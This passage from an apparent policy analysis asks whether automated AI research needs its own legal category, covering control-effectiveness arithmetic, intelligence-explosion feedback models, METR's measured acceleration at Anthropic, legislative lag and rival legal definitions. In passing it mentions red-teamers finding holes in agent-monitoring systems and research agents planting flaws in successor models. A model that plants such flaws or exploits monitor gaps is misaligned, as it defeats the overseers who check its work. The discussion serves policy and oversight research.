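| Underlying risk triples, but controls improve | 1.8% | 97% | 0.05% |

If both happen, the residual risk is 12 times its initial level. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.6% to about 7%.

Controls that remove 90% of the risk leave 10% of it, and controls that remove 60% leave 40%. The fall from 90% to 60% makes the controls only a third less effective, but it quadruples the share of risk that remains. In this example, that is a larger effect than the tripling of the underlying risk.

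If automation only triples the underlying risk, regulators in the existing domains can probably handle it. They would have to raise the effectiveness of the controls from 90% to just under 97% to bring the residual risk back to 0.06%. This might be expensive, but it is an ordinary part of regulating biological or cyber risk and doesn't require a new category.

If automation also weakens the controls, it is less clear that each regulator could repair its own. Suppose the risk is divided equally, so that the residual risk in each domain rises from 0.02% to 0.24%. The biology and cyber regulators would each see that their tests had become less reliable. Both might have the same problem, for example that AI agents now wrote the tests and too few people understood them. Neither regulator would be responsible for fixing that, but a rule on automated research could make someone responsible.

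So the case for a separate rule depends largely on whether automation weakens the controls themselves. It might, because any delay in responding to a monitor's warning allows more harm when agents work faster. But AI could also help improve the controls. In the last row of the table, the controls improve enough that the risk is slightly lower than before automation began.

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. According to the ISO vocabulary, controls don't always have the intended effect. In older industries, people have learned from long experience where controls fail, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence for controls on frontier AI as "severely limited", because many are new and have little or no record of use in real conditions. So nobody could claim even the example's starting figure of 90% for a real company. Regulators could measure how many planted flaws get through,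 then repeat the test as agents take on more of the research. The case for a separate rule would strengthen if the detection rate fell and weaken if it held steady.

### Rules for a risk factor

A risk factor can still deserve its own rule. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide for disaster planners, says it is critical to understand and address risk drivers, and counts climate change among them because it can affect hazards, exposure and vulnerability together. Automated AI research has a similarly wide reach if it weakens the controls in several domains at once.

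The rule would need to do something that the domain rules don't. In the example, a rule that restored the controls from 60% to 80% would halve the residual risk, from 0.72% to 0.36%. Repeating the biological tests under this rule might achieve very little. Independent checks on the training data and safety tests that agents produce would be much more useful, because every domain relies on them. The rule would also have drawbacks, since, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes, dealing with one risk can create others. Limits on research agents could slow the safety research that would improve the controls.

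In principle, a regulator could deal with the problem without naming automated research by setting a limit on the total residual risk. With a limit of 0.1% a year, the company in the example would pass before automation and fail as soon as the underlying risk tripled, whatever the cause. Some older industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

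AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than a limit on total risk. Such a limit would need reliable estimates of both the danger and how well the controls work, and neither exists yet. Until they do, a regulator can more easily check who reviewed an agent's work than whether the yearly risk is 0.06% or 0.72%.

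## Whether AI progress would outrun institutions

Rules for separate risk domains work worst against dangers that arrive too fast for anyone to prepare. That weakness matters only if AI progress becomes much faster than lawmaking, safety testing and building defences. Researchers have used a simple model to try to work out whether it could. In the model, AI systems improve their successors' software, meaning the training methods, data and code, but not the chips.

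### The feedback model

If a company has fully automated its research, each improvement in its software affects the next one in two ways. The company gains research labour, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. But it has also used up some of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

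Chan and colleagues express this with an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Each doubling of A then multiplies the percentage rate of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, because of the extra labour, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>, because new ideas are harder to find.

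The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, a net gain of about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The rest is arithmetic:

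| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes | Time since full automation | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11.4 times |

Within about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. At a steady pace, the software would have doubled fewer than four times in that period. But nobody has reached full automation, and the result holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

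### How much to trust the estimate of r

The central estimates are all above 1, but the 90% intervals for the three subfields are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which full automation would produce no acceleration.

The average λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. Researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work, so the standard theory caps λ at 1, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the high λ affects the timing more than the direction.

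Chan and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that the historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on those chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If some of the progress did depend on added chips, r would be lower in a company whose software improved rapidly while its stock of chips hardly grew.

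Other simplifications could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a cleverer AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result either way.

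Economists have tested equations of this kind against economies and industries that grew by a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether the equations still work for something that doubles every few weeks.

### Chips, data and tasks that AI can't do

Automated research would have plenty of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do as much work each day as 20 million human researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

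These 20 million would also need chips for their experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, and its largest training run then grows tenfold. If experiments have to grow in proportion to be informative, the company can run only ten a month on the same chips, however many researchers it has. Chan and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, based on limited data, suggests a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need to grow in this way. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, and companies use the freed compute to train larger models.

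It is unclear whether experiments need to grow. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and millions of automated researchers might get better at it. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one. Only the AI companies have the records that could settle this.

Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change some training code and soon see whether the change helped. The approach works less well in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A model could therefore become much better at AI research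 well before it became much better at designing viruses, which would give biosecurity officials more time than the overall pace of AI progress suggests.

Some research tasks may be impossible to automate. If a tenth of the research process still takes people as long as it does now, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to explosive AI progress despite such tasks. But they know of no data on which tasks those would be.

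### The time between generations

Training runs are harder to speed up than coding. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor that can itself do research. He shows that it largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

In the most extreme version of the feedback model, capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the mathematics describes how sharply progress could accelerate before some limit stopped it. Ord proves that capability can't follow such a curve unless the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes six months, a company gets four generations in two years, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is.

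Ord argues that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, a possibility that the usual equations leave out. If successive improvements were twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the last system would still be more than 30,000 times as capable as the first. Ord also warns that bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. In this example, a regulator would see only three models between the first and the last.

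*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) quantifies how the delay between AI generations limits self-improvement. Its model measures how many equal gains in the next generation each gain in research ability produces, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Gains compound if this number is above one and die away if it is below one. If the number is 2 and a generation takes six months, adding researchers or chips will speed up progress for a while, but an extra gain cannot more than double every six months unless the company shortens the cycle.

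A three-month training run is therefore a brake on the loop today, but it may not remain one if companies find ways around it.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of how far this has gone. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and figures on code and headcount. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees, according to extracts thezvi published. They then compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025.

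The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

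Measures of how much AI helps individual employees are much higher than this. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculates that this implies each researcher gets a bit more than twice as much done, if the code is as good as before.

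| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity | About 12 times |
| Code merged per day | 8 times |
| Output per researcher, as Kwa infers it from the code | More than 2 times |
| Pace of improvement in models' scores | 1.9 times |

A speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in AI progress, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job and researchers' work is only part of what makes a model better. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fourfold speed-up of every employee's work would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The same post put the real speed-up at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. That estimate now looks too low if METR is right about the pace and its cause.

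METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, and it compares recent progress with 2023 to 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period. In the other direction, some growth rates have risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop further AI progress in the next 12 months. This is the most important finding for whether institutions can keep up, but it is also the hardest to check. METR says it isn't confident in the conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Infobae reports that METR concedes the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

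### Why public measures show less

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks of models from different companies, showed no recent speed-up when the Institute for Progress checked in August, though it had shown one earlier. In April, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

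That episode is a reason not to read too much into a change of pace. The pace of progress roughly doubled or tripled on some measures while AI wrote very little of the companies' code. New training methods and heavier use of computing power apparently caused the increase, and something similar could account for part of Anthropic's acceleration.

Unreleased models explain some of the difference between METR and Epoch. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and adding new internal models raised its estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate was already 1.7 without the new models, so they can't explain the whole difference. Another likely reason is that Anthropic was catching up. A company can double its own pace while the best model from any company improves about as fast as before.

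### The loop does not yet sustain itself

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that AI research has become self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses that term only when AI systems alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. If Anthropic stopped hiring and bought no more chips, but its progress kept accelerating, its AI research would be self-sustaining by this definition.

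On their analysis, which Chan and colleagues summarise, AI's productivity gains had not reached that level by the summer. METR's findings are consistent with this. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, though the company's compute was still growing. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

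The start of a self-sustaining loop could be hard to see. In Burtsev's model, one company can make rapid progress just because it has a lot of money, while another can look normal even after passing the point at which gains build on each other, because the effect is small at first. Telling the two apart requires data from several generations of models on how much each one helped to build the next, which a graph of benchmark scores doesn't show.

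### How long laws and evaluations take

The speed of institutions is easier to measure than the speed of AI progress. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during negotiations. California passed SB 53 much faster, but it had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

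| Law | Proposed | In force | Enforcement possible | Time from proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
| SB 53, counted from the start of SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Nearly 2 years |
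| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed | No date | Over 4 months so far |

Europe's five years include a two-year wait after the Act entered into force, which gave companies and officials time to prepare. If AI had progressed at twice its usual pace, Europe's law would have taken effect after more than ten years' worth of progress, and California's single year would have contained two years' worth.

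Governments move faster when a law already gives them the power to act. The EU's code of practice went from a first draft to a final list of risks in eight months because the AI Act already required a code. American officials held up the full release of GPT-5.6 this summer without having to wait for Congress.

Evaluations take less time than laws, but they are still slow compared with AI development. Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 5 November, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research, 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the end of the period it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, based on the dates in The Indian Express. At the pace METR estimates,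 113 days brings about as much progress as seven months did at the old rate.

The delay mattered because the review corrected the record. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Similarly, Anthropic's February report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and in May METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this.

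Narrower checks take less time. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for holes in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and later another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. All three found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is short enough to keep up if the pace of AI progress doubles, but at ten times the pace, as much progress would happen in those three weeks as now happens in about seven months.

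### When the safeguards take 18 months

Even a small acceleration in AI progress can cause trouble. Suppose a dangerous ability would take 24 months to mature at the old pace, and society needs 18 months from today to prepare a safeguard. If progress sped up by more than a third, the ability would arrive before the safeguard was ready.

| Pace of progress | Danger matures after | Safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
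| Unchanged | 24 months | 6 months early |
| 1.3 times | 18.5 months | 2 weeks early |
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 3 times | 8 months | 10 months late |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | Nearly 16 months late |

The safeguard arrives in time only if progress speeds up by less than a third. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, a speedup of 1.3 times, it arrives just in time, and at the high end, 3 times, it arrives ten months late. So in this example, the doubling that METR has measured would be enough for institutions to fall behind, even without an intelligence explosion.

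The table assumes that the pace of progress jumps once and then stays constant, but in Chan and colleagues' model it keeps rising. If full automation began today, with progress starting at the old pace, 24 months' worth of software progress would take about 14 months, and the safeguard would be four months late. If officials waited for proof that the pace had doubled, they would start work in the tenth month, with only about five months left.

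But the danger may not depend on software alone. Suppose that half of the 24 months is laboratory work that AI can't speed up. If the software work goes twice as fast, the danger takes 18 months to mature, and the safeguard, which also takes 18, is ready just in time. At ten times the pace, the danger takes just over 13 months, and the safeguard is late. AI could also speed up the safeguard. If half of its 18 months is software work that accelerates equally, it will be ready in 13.5 months at twice the pace and in about 10 at ten times. The result therefore depends on which side has more physical work to do, which is why vaccines are more likely than security patches to come too late.

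### A separate category or faster institutions

The obvious remedy for slow institutions is to make them faster, and much of that work isn't specific to automated research. A government can write emergency plans, give an agency standing powers, and pay for vaccine factories before it needs them. Chan and colleagues also suggest using AI in government itself so that officials can respond more quickly. These measures would help just as much if AI progress sped up because companies bought more chips.

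A distinct category, by contrast, would need a law, which would take one to five years, judging by the record so far. The law would come too late if legislators began only once progress had clearly accelerated. This risk of delay is a reason to settle the question early or to let an agency amend the list, as Europe's eight-month code suggests is possible, but it is not specifically a reason to create a distinct category.

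If AI progress ran at twice its old pace, institutions could keep up by working faster. In the example, they would have to cut 18 months of preparation to 12, which is hard but imaginable. At ten times the old pace, they would have to cut it to about ten weeks. No reform will reliably get a vaccine through trials and into production, or a contested case through the courts, in that time. Beyond some point, the only way to gain time is to delay the danger.

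Ord lists some ways to do that, including a monthly limit on capability increases and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels. Burtsev's model helps to show what such measures would achieve. A cap on computing power would slow progress but, in the simplest version of the model, wouldn't change whether gains build on each other. A compulsory review between generations would lengthen the cycle. For example, if the reproduction number is 2 and the review extends the cycle from three months to six, extra gains can double at most once every six months instead of once every three.

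A law could require this review for every frontier model without mentioning automated research. The rule would then also cover a sudden advance by human researchers, which might leave society equally unprepared. Supporters of a distinct category can reply that such a rule would burden companies whose progress was fast but showed no sign of being self-reinforcing. To exempt those companies, the regulator would have to know how much of the acceleration came from AI.

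The timing argument therefore most strongly supports the mildest form of a distinct category, a duty to report. A regulator can't tell whether r is above 1 without knowing how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and only the company has those figures. Regulators enforcing existing rules on biology or cyberattacks have no reason to ask for them.

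The same regulator would need reports from all the leading companies. Employees change jobs, firms copy each other's methods, and one company's model may help write another's code. In Burtsev's model, gains can therefore build on each other across the industry even when they would die away within each company alone. Each firm could then truthfully report that its own loop wasn't self-sustaining, and only someone who saw all the reports together would notice that the industry-wide loop was.

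## Whether the category can be defined in law

Even a duty to file a report needs a definition, because companies have to know whether they must file one. Lawmakers could define automated AI research by what a company does, by what its models can do, by how much of the work people have handed over, or by how much faster the models improve. A bill might apply to a company if one of these is true:

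- **Activity:** The company uses AI systems to do research or engineering on AI models.
- **Capability:** It has a model that can complete, unaided, an AI research project that would take an expert a week.
- **Share of work:** AI systems do at least half of its AI research, with people only supervising.
- **Effect:** AI has at least doubled the pace at which its models improve.

The week and the half are invented for illustration. The doubling is the line Anthropic has drawn for itself.

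### Four answers about one company

Anthropic has published enough about its research for us to try all four definitions on it.

Claude's research work easily meets the activity definition. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the company's AI research, meaning it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the figure of over 80% for code written by Claude is the share of lines merged into the company's production code that its tracking system could attribute to Claude. This is a narrower measure than the share of work Claude does. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

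The 26% of research that Claude "leads" is a broader measure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated this figure. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, which none of the measured work had reached. At 26%, Anthropic would not meet the share definition.

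Nobody can say whether Claude Mythos Preview meets the capability definition. METR found that the model could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but its tests can't measure much beyond that, so they can't show whether the model could handle tasks that take a working week of about 40 hours. METR's measure also requires a model to succeed only half the time, so a law would have to specify how reliable the model must be.

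The answer under the effect definition changed during the autumn. In September, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In November, METR put the figure at 1.9, and Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold, based partly on models it had not yet built. A law would have to specify whether such forecasts count.

| Definition | Evidence about Anthropic | Who measured it | Does Anthropic meet it? |
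|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of research | Claude, for Anthropic | Yes |
| Capability | Tasks of at least 16 hours | METR | Unknown |
| Share of work, by code | Over 80% of merged lines | Anthropic | Yes |
| Share of work, by tasks | Claude leads 26% | Claude, for Anthropic | No |
| Effect | At least 1.5 times the old pace in September, 1.9 in November | Anthropic, then METR | Not clearly in September, but yes by its own account in November |

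### What each definition covers and how to get around it

The activity definition is the easiest to verify, because an auditor only has to find AI tools in use, but it is also the least informative. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google reports something similar for almost all its work on code. The definition would cover every large developer and many start-ups and university laboratories. It would not distinguish a programmer who accepts a few AI suggestions from a company whose agents run experiments all night. A company might still avoid it by hiring a contractor to do the AI-assisted work.

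A list of specific tasks would make the legal definition more precise. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on the database economists use to break jobs into tasks. A law could cover only the most sensitive ones, such as designing safety tests. But Epoch AI calls its list a first version and asks readers to point out missing tasks, and a fixed legal list would soon be incomplete too.

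A capability definition covers a company before it hands any work over to AI, but it would miss a company that got a great deal of research out of many less capable agents. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A capability threshold set at full automation would also miss that earlier speed-up.

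Outside testers with access to the model could verify a capability, but the result would depend heavily on the test. Anthropic took real research sessions, stopped them partway and asked its models for the next step. At 129 moments where the researcher had gone off course, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would prefer to be tested on the second set.

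Tests also stop being useful as AI systems improve. On CORE-Bench, which checks whether a model can reproduce published research, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A law that named this test in 2024 might have taken effect just as the test became obsolete. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes existing benchmarks as insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research.

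The share of work done by AI is closer to what worries people about oversight, because it would cover a company that had handed over its research even if progress was no faster. But it is hard to decide which tasks to count. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and agents then add 300 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now does 75% of the tasks, although people still do everything they did before. Something like this happened in April, when Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected to such measures in a comment because having AI changes what work a company does.

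The reported share of research tasks done by AI could also understate its role. Choosing what to study might count as one task among hundreds, so AI could take it over without changing the share much. A company close to the limit could also lower its reported share by asking employees to click "approve" on results they hadn't read. An inspector with access to work records and staff could probably detect this, but so far Claude has been the main rater of its own work at Anthropic.

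*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital, such as computing power, rather than labour. An accountant could check that figure, but it would also rise if the company bought chips for experiments that people had designed.

The effect definition most directly targets an intelligence explosion, so it would miss a company whose agents planted flaws in new models while progress continued at its usual pace. It also requires someone to work out how much AI sped up progress, and experts disagree enough about this that two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. When Anthropic's staff thought Mythos had made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research guessed that staff working about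 five times as fast would be enough.

A company could also try to avoid a threshold by choosing an unusually fast period as its baseline, so that its recent progress looked ordinary. Only someone with access to internal data could detect this. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to an Associated Press report on NewsBreak, but it depends on companies for access to their models. A regulator would need the power to demand that access.

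### Why researchers doubted a red line

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted the 25 interviews that Lermen cites, which they report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits.

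Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The interviewees agreed much less about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The central difficulty, according to a forecasting researcher, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent.

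A law could forbid any model that scores above 90% on a certain test of research skill. Anyone with the model could check the score, but a model might score that high without speeding up research at all. A law could instead forbid AI systems to improve themselves. This is much closer to the danger, but people would disagree about when it had happened. One objection in the interviews was that even a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, makes automatic improvements.

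The researchers also had practical doubts. One at a leading company called it "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following such rules. Another feared that a red line would block useful work if it came too early and be useless if it came too late. A third thought automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, and their most common suggestions included compulsory reports on the progress of automation.

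The study's interviewers described automated AI research as the work of systems that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They chose this over an older, stricter definition, which required systems to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Today's systems almost certainly meet the first definition, but there is no public evidence that they meet the second. The 20 researchers may therefore have had different things in mind when they ranked the risk.

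Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 accepted, so the sample was small and not random. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude helped classify the researchers' positions. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic has since reported. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, but the argument about concrete red lines doesn't depend on how many researchers made it.

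### Three invented cases

Suppose a large developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research. Its best model can complete week-long research projects unaided. AI leads 30% of the company's research and has sped up its progress by a factor of 1.6.

A six-person university group tunes small open models. It rents an agent that runs experiments overnight and does 70% of the group's research tasks. With the agent, the group improves its models three times as fast as before.

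The third organisation sells a coding assistant and spends $200 million a year on AI research. The model behind the assistant can also complete week-long AI research projects. The firm uses the model in its own research, but people still lead 80% of the work, and progress is only 1.2 times as fast as it would be without the model.

| Organisation | Activity | Capability | Share of work | Effect |
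|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Covered | Covered | Not covered, at 30% | Not covered, at 1.6 times |
| University group | Covered | Not covered, unless renting a model counts | Covered, at 70% | Covered, at 3 times |
| Coding assistant firm | Covered | Covered | Not covered, at 20% | Not covered, at 1.2 times |

The share and effect definitions cover the university group but not the large developer, which is the opposite of what most supporters of a rule want. This is because both definitions depend on ratios, and a small group can automate most of a very small amount of research.

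A spending threshold of $1 billion, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would exempt both the university group and the coding assistant firm. The second exemption is harder to justify, because the assistant could speed up research at every AI company that buys it. Companies above the threshold would have to report the gain themselves, but nobody would have to report it for companies below it, so a capability test for the product might be a useful addition.

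The large developer would still fall outside the share and effect definitions. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds to 25% and 1.5 times, but small differences in measurement would then decide whether the law applied. It would be simpler to base the duty to report on spending and activity, and to require companies to include share and effect in their reports. A dispute over whether AI leads 24% or 26% of the work would then affect only one line of a report.

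This works less well for compulsory safeguards or a licence, which need a trigger. Chan and colleagues leave policymakers to decide where to set it. Relying on several measures would make the trigger harder to game. For instance, the law could require an independent assessor to review any large developer that met either the capability or the share definition. The developer in the example would then be reviewed because of its model's capability, even though AI leads less than half of its research.

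### Chips, synthetic data and safety research

Some work, such as using AI to design computer chips, is hard to place under any of the four definitions. Better chips make better AI possible, but Chan and colleagues treat chip design separately from software because new hardware usually takes years to manufacture, while a company can use better software in its research almost immediately. A law concerned with rapid feedback could therefore cover improvements that run on a company's existing chips, such as faster code, but not the design of new chips. That would leave out a slower feedback loop that could still matter over several years.

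The legal definition should probably include synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI system writes. Chan and colleagues count it among software advances, and a flawed model could pass its flaws to a successor through it. But the usual measures of AI's contribution barely capture it. An engineer might start a job with one command and get a billion examples. Measured by lines of code, AI has done almost nothing, and measured by tasks, a person may have led the work. A law meant to protect oversight would do better to base its test on how much of the training data AI wrote and who checked it.

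A law on automated AI research can also cover safety research. In Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two people had closed about 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, so a university could plausibly afford a similar project. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people wrote the scoring rules.

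Limits on automated research could restrict safety work more than other research. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the power used for research that AI carried out. That week, safety work used about twice as large a share of its computing power for AI-run research as Anthropic's AI research did overall.

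These figures also show that a company can account for safety work separately. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked how it classified the work, and the company itself calls computing power an imperfect measure of attention to safety. The classification could determine which projects were legal under a ban or cap that exempted safety work. It would matter little under a reporting duty, because companies could report all their automated research and list safety work separately.

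### Vaguer than "loss of control"?

A legal category can work without a sharp boundary, since laws already rely on terms that nobody can define exactly. To apply part of California's definition of catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether a model acted without meaningful human oversight. The European Union regulates "systemic risk", which is an even broader term.

But California's phrase matters mainly after something has gone badly wrong, when a court could study the logs of one incident and ask who was supervising the model. Automated research is a matter of degree, and every large developer does some of it daily. A vague boundary could therefore affect thousands of routine decisions, such as whether an agent may start a training run overnight.

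In another respect, automated research is easier to define than dangerous autonomous behaviour, which the Frontier Model Forum admits there is no established way to assess. For automated research, companies can at least count lines of code, rate tasks and compare the pace of progress from year to year. These methods give different results because they measure different things, but legislators can specify which measure applies.

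The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it exceeds a compute threshold, which suggests how a law can combine a broad term with a number. A law on automated research could similarly presume that a company had reached an advanced stage once it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and AI led a quarter of the work. The company, which would have the relevant evidence, could try to show otherwise. The regulator would need the power to change the numbers, since Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

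How much vagueness is acceptable also depends on the duty. Misunderstanding a reporting rule may lead a company to file an unnecessary report, while misunderstanding a ban like Khanna's may lead it to abandon lawful research or break the law by accident. A ban or a pause would also need more than a definition of automated research. Anthropic, which supports having the option of a coordinated pause, says the rules would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. It also warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

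## What precedents for regulating enabling technologies show

Arms control inspectors count reactor fuel even when it is in storage and threatens nobody, because a government could turn it into a bomb. Governments also have special rules for chemical ingredients, pathogen research and bank borrowing, all of which can make other harms possible or worse. They tried special rules for encryption but largely abandoned them, and many have declined to write any for gene editing.

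### Uranium enrichment

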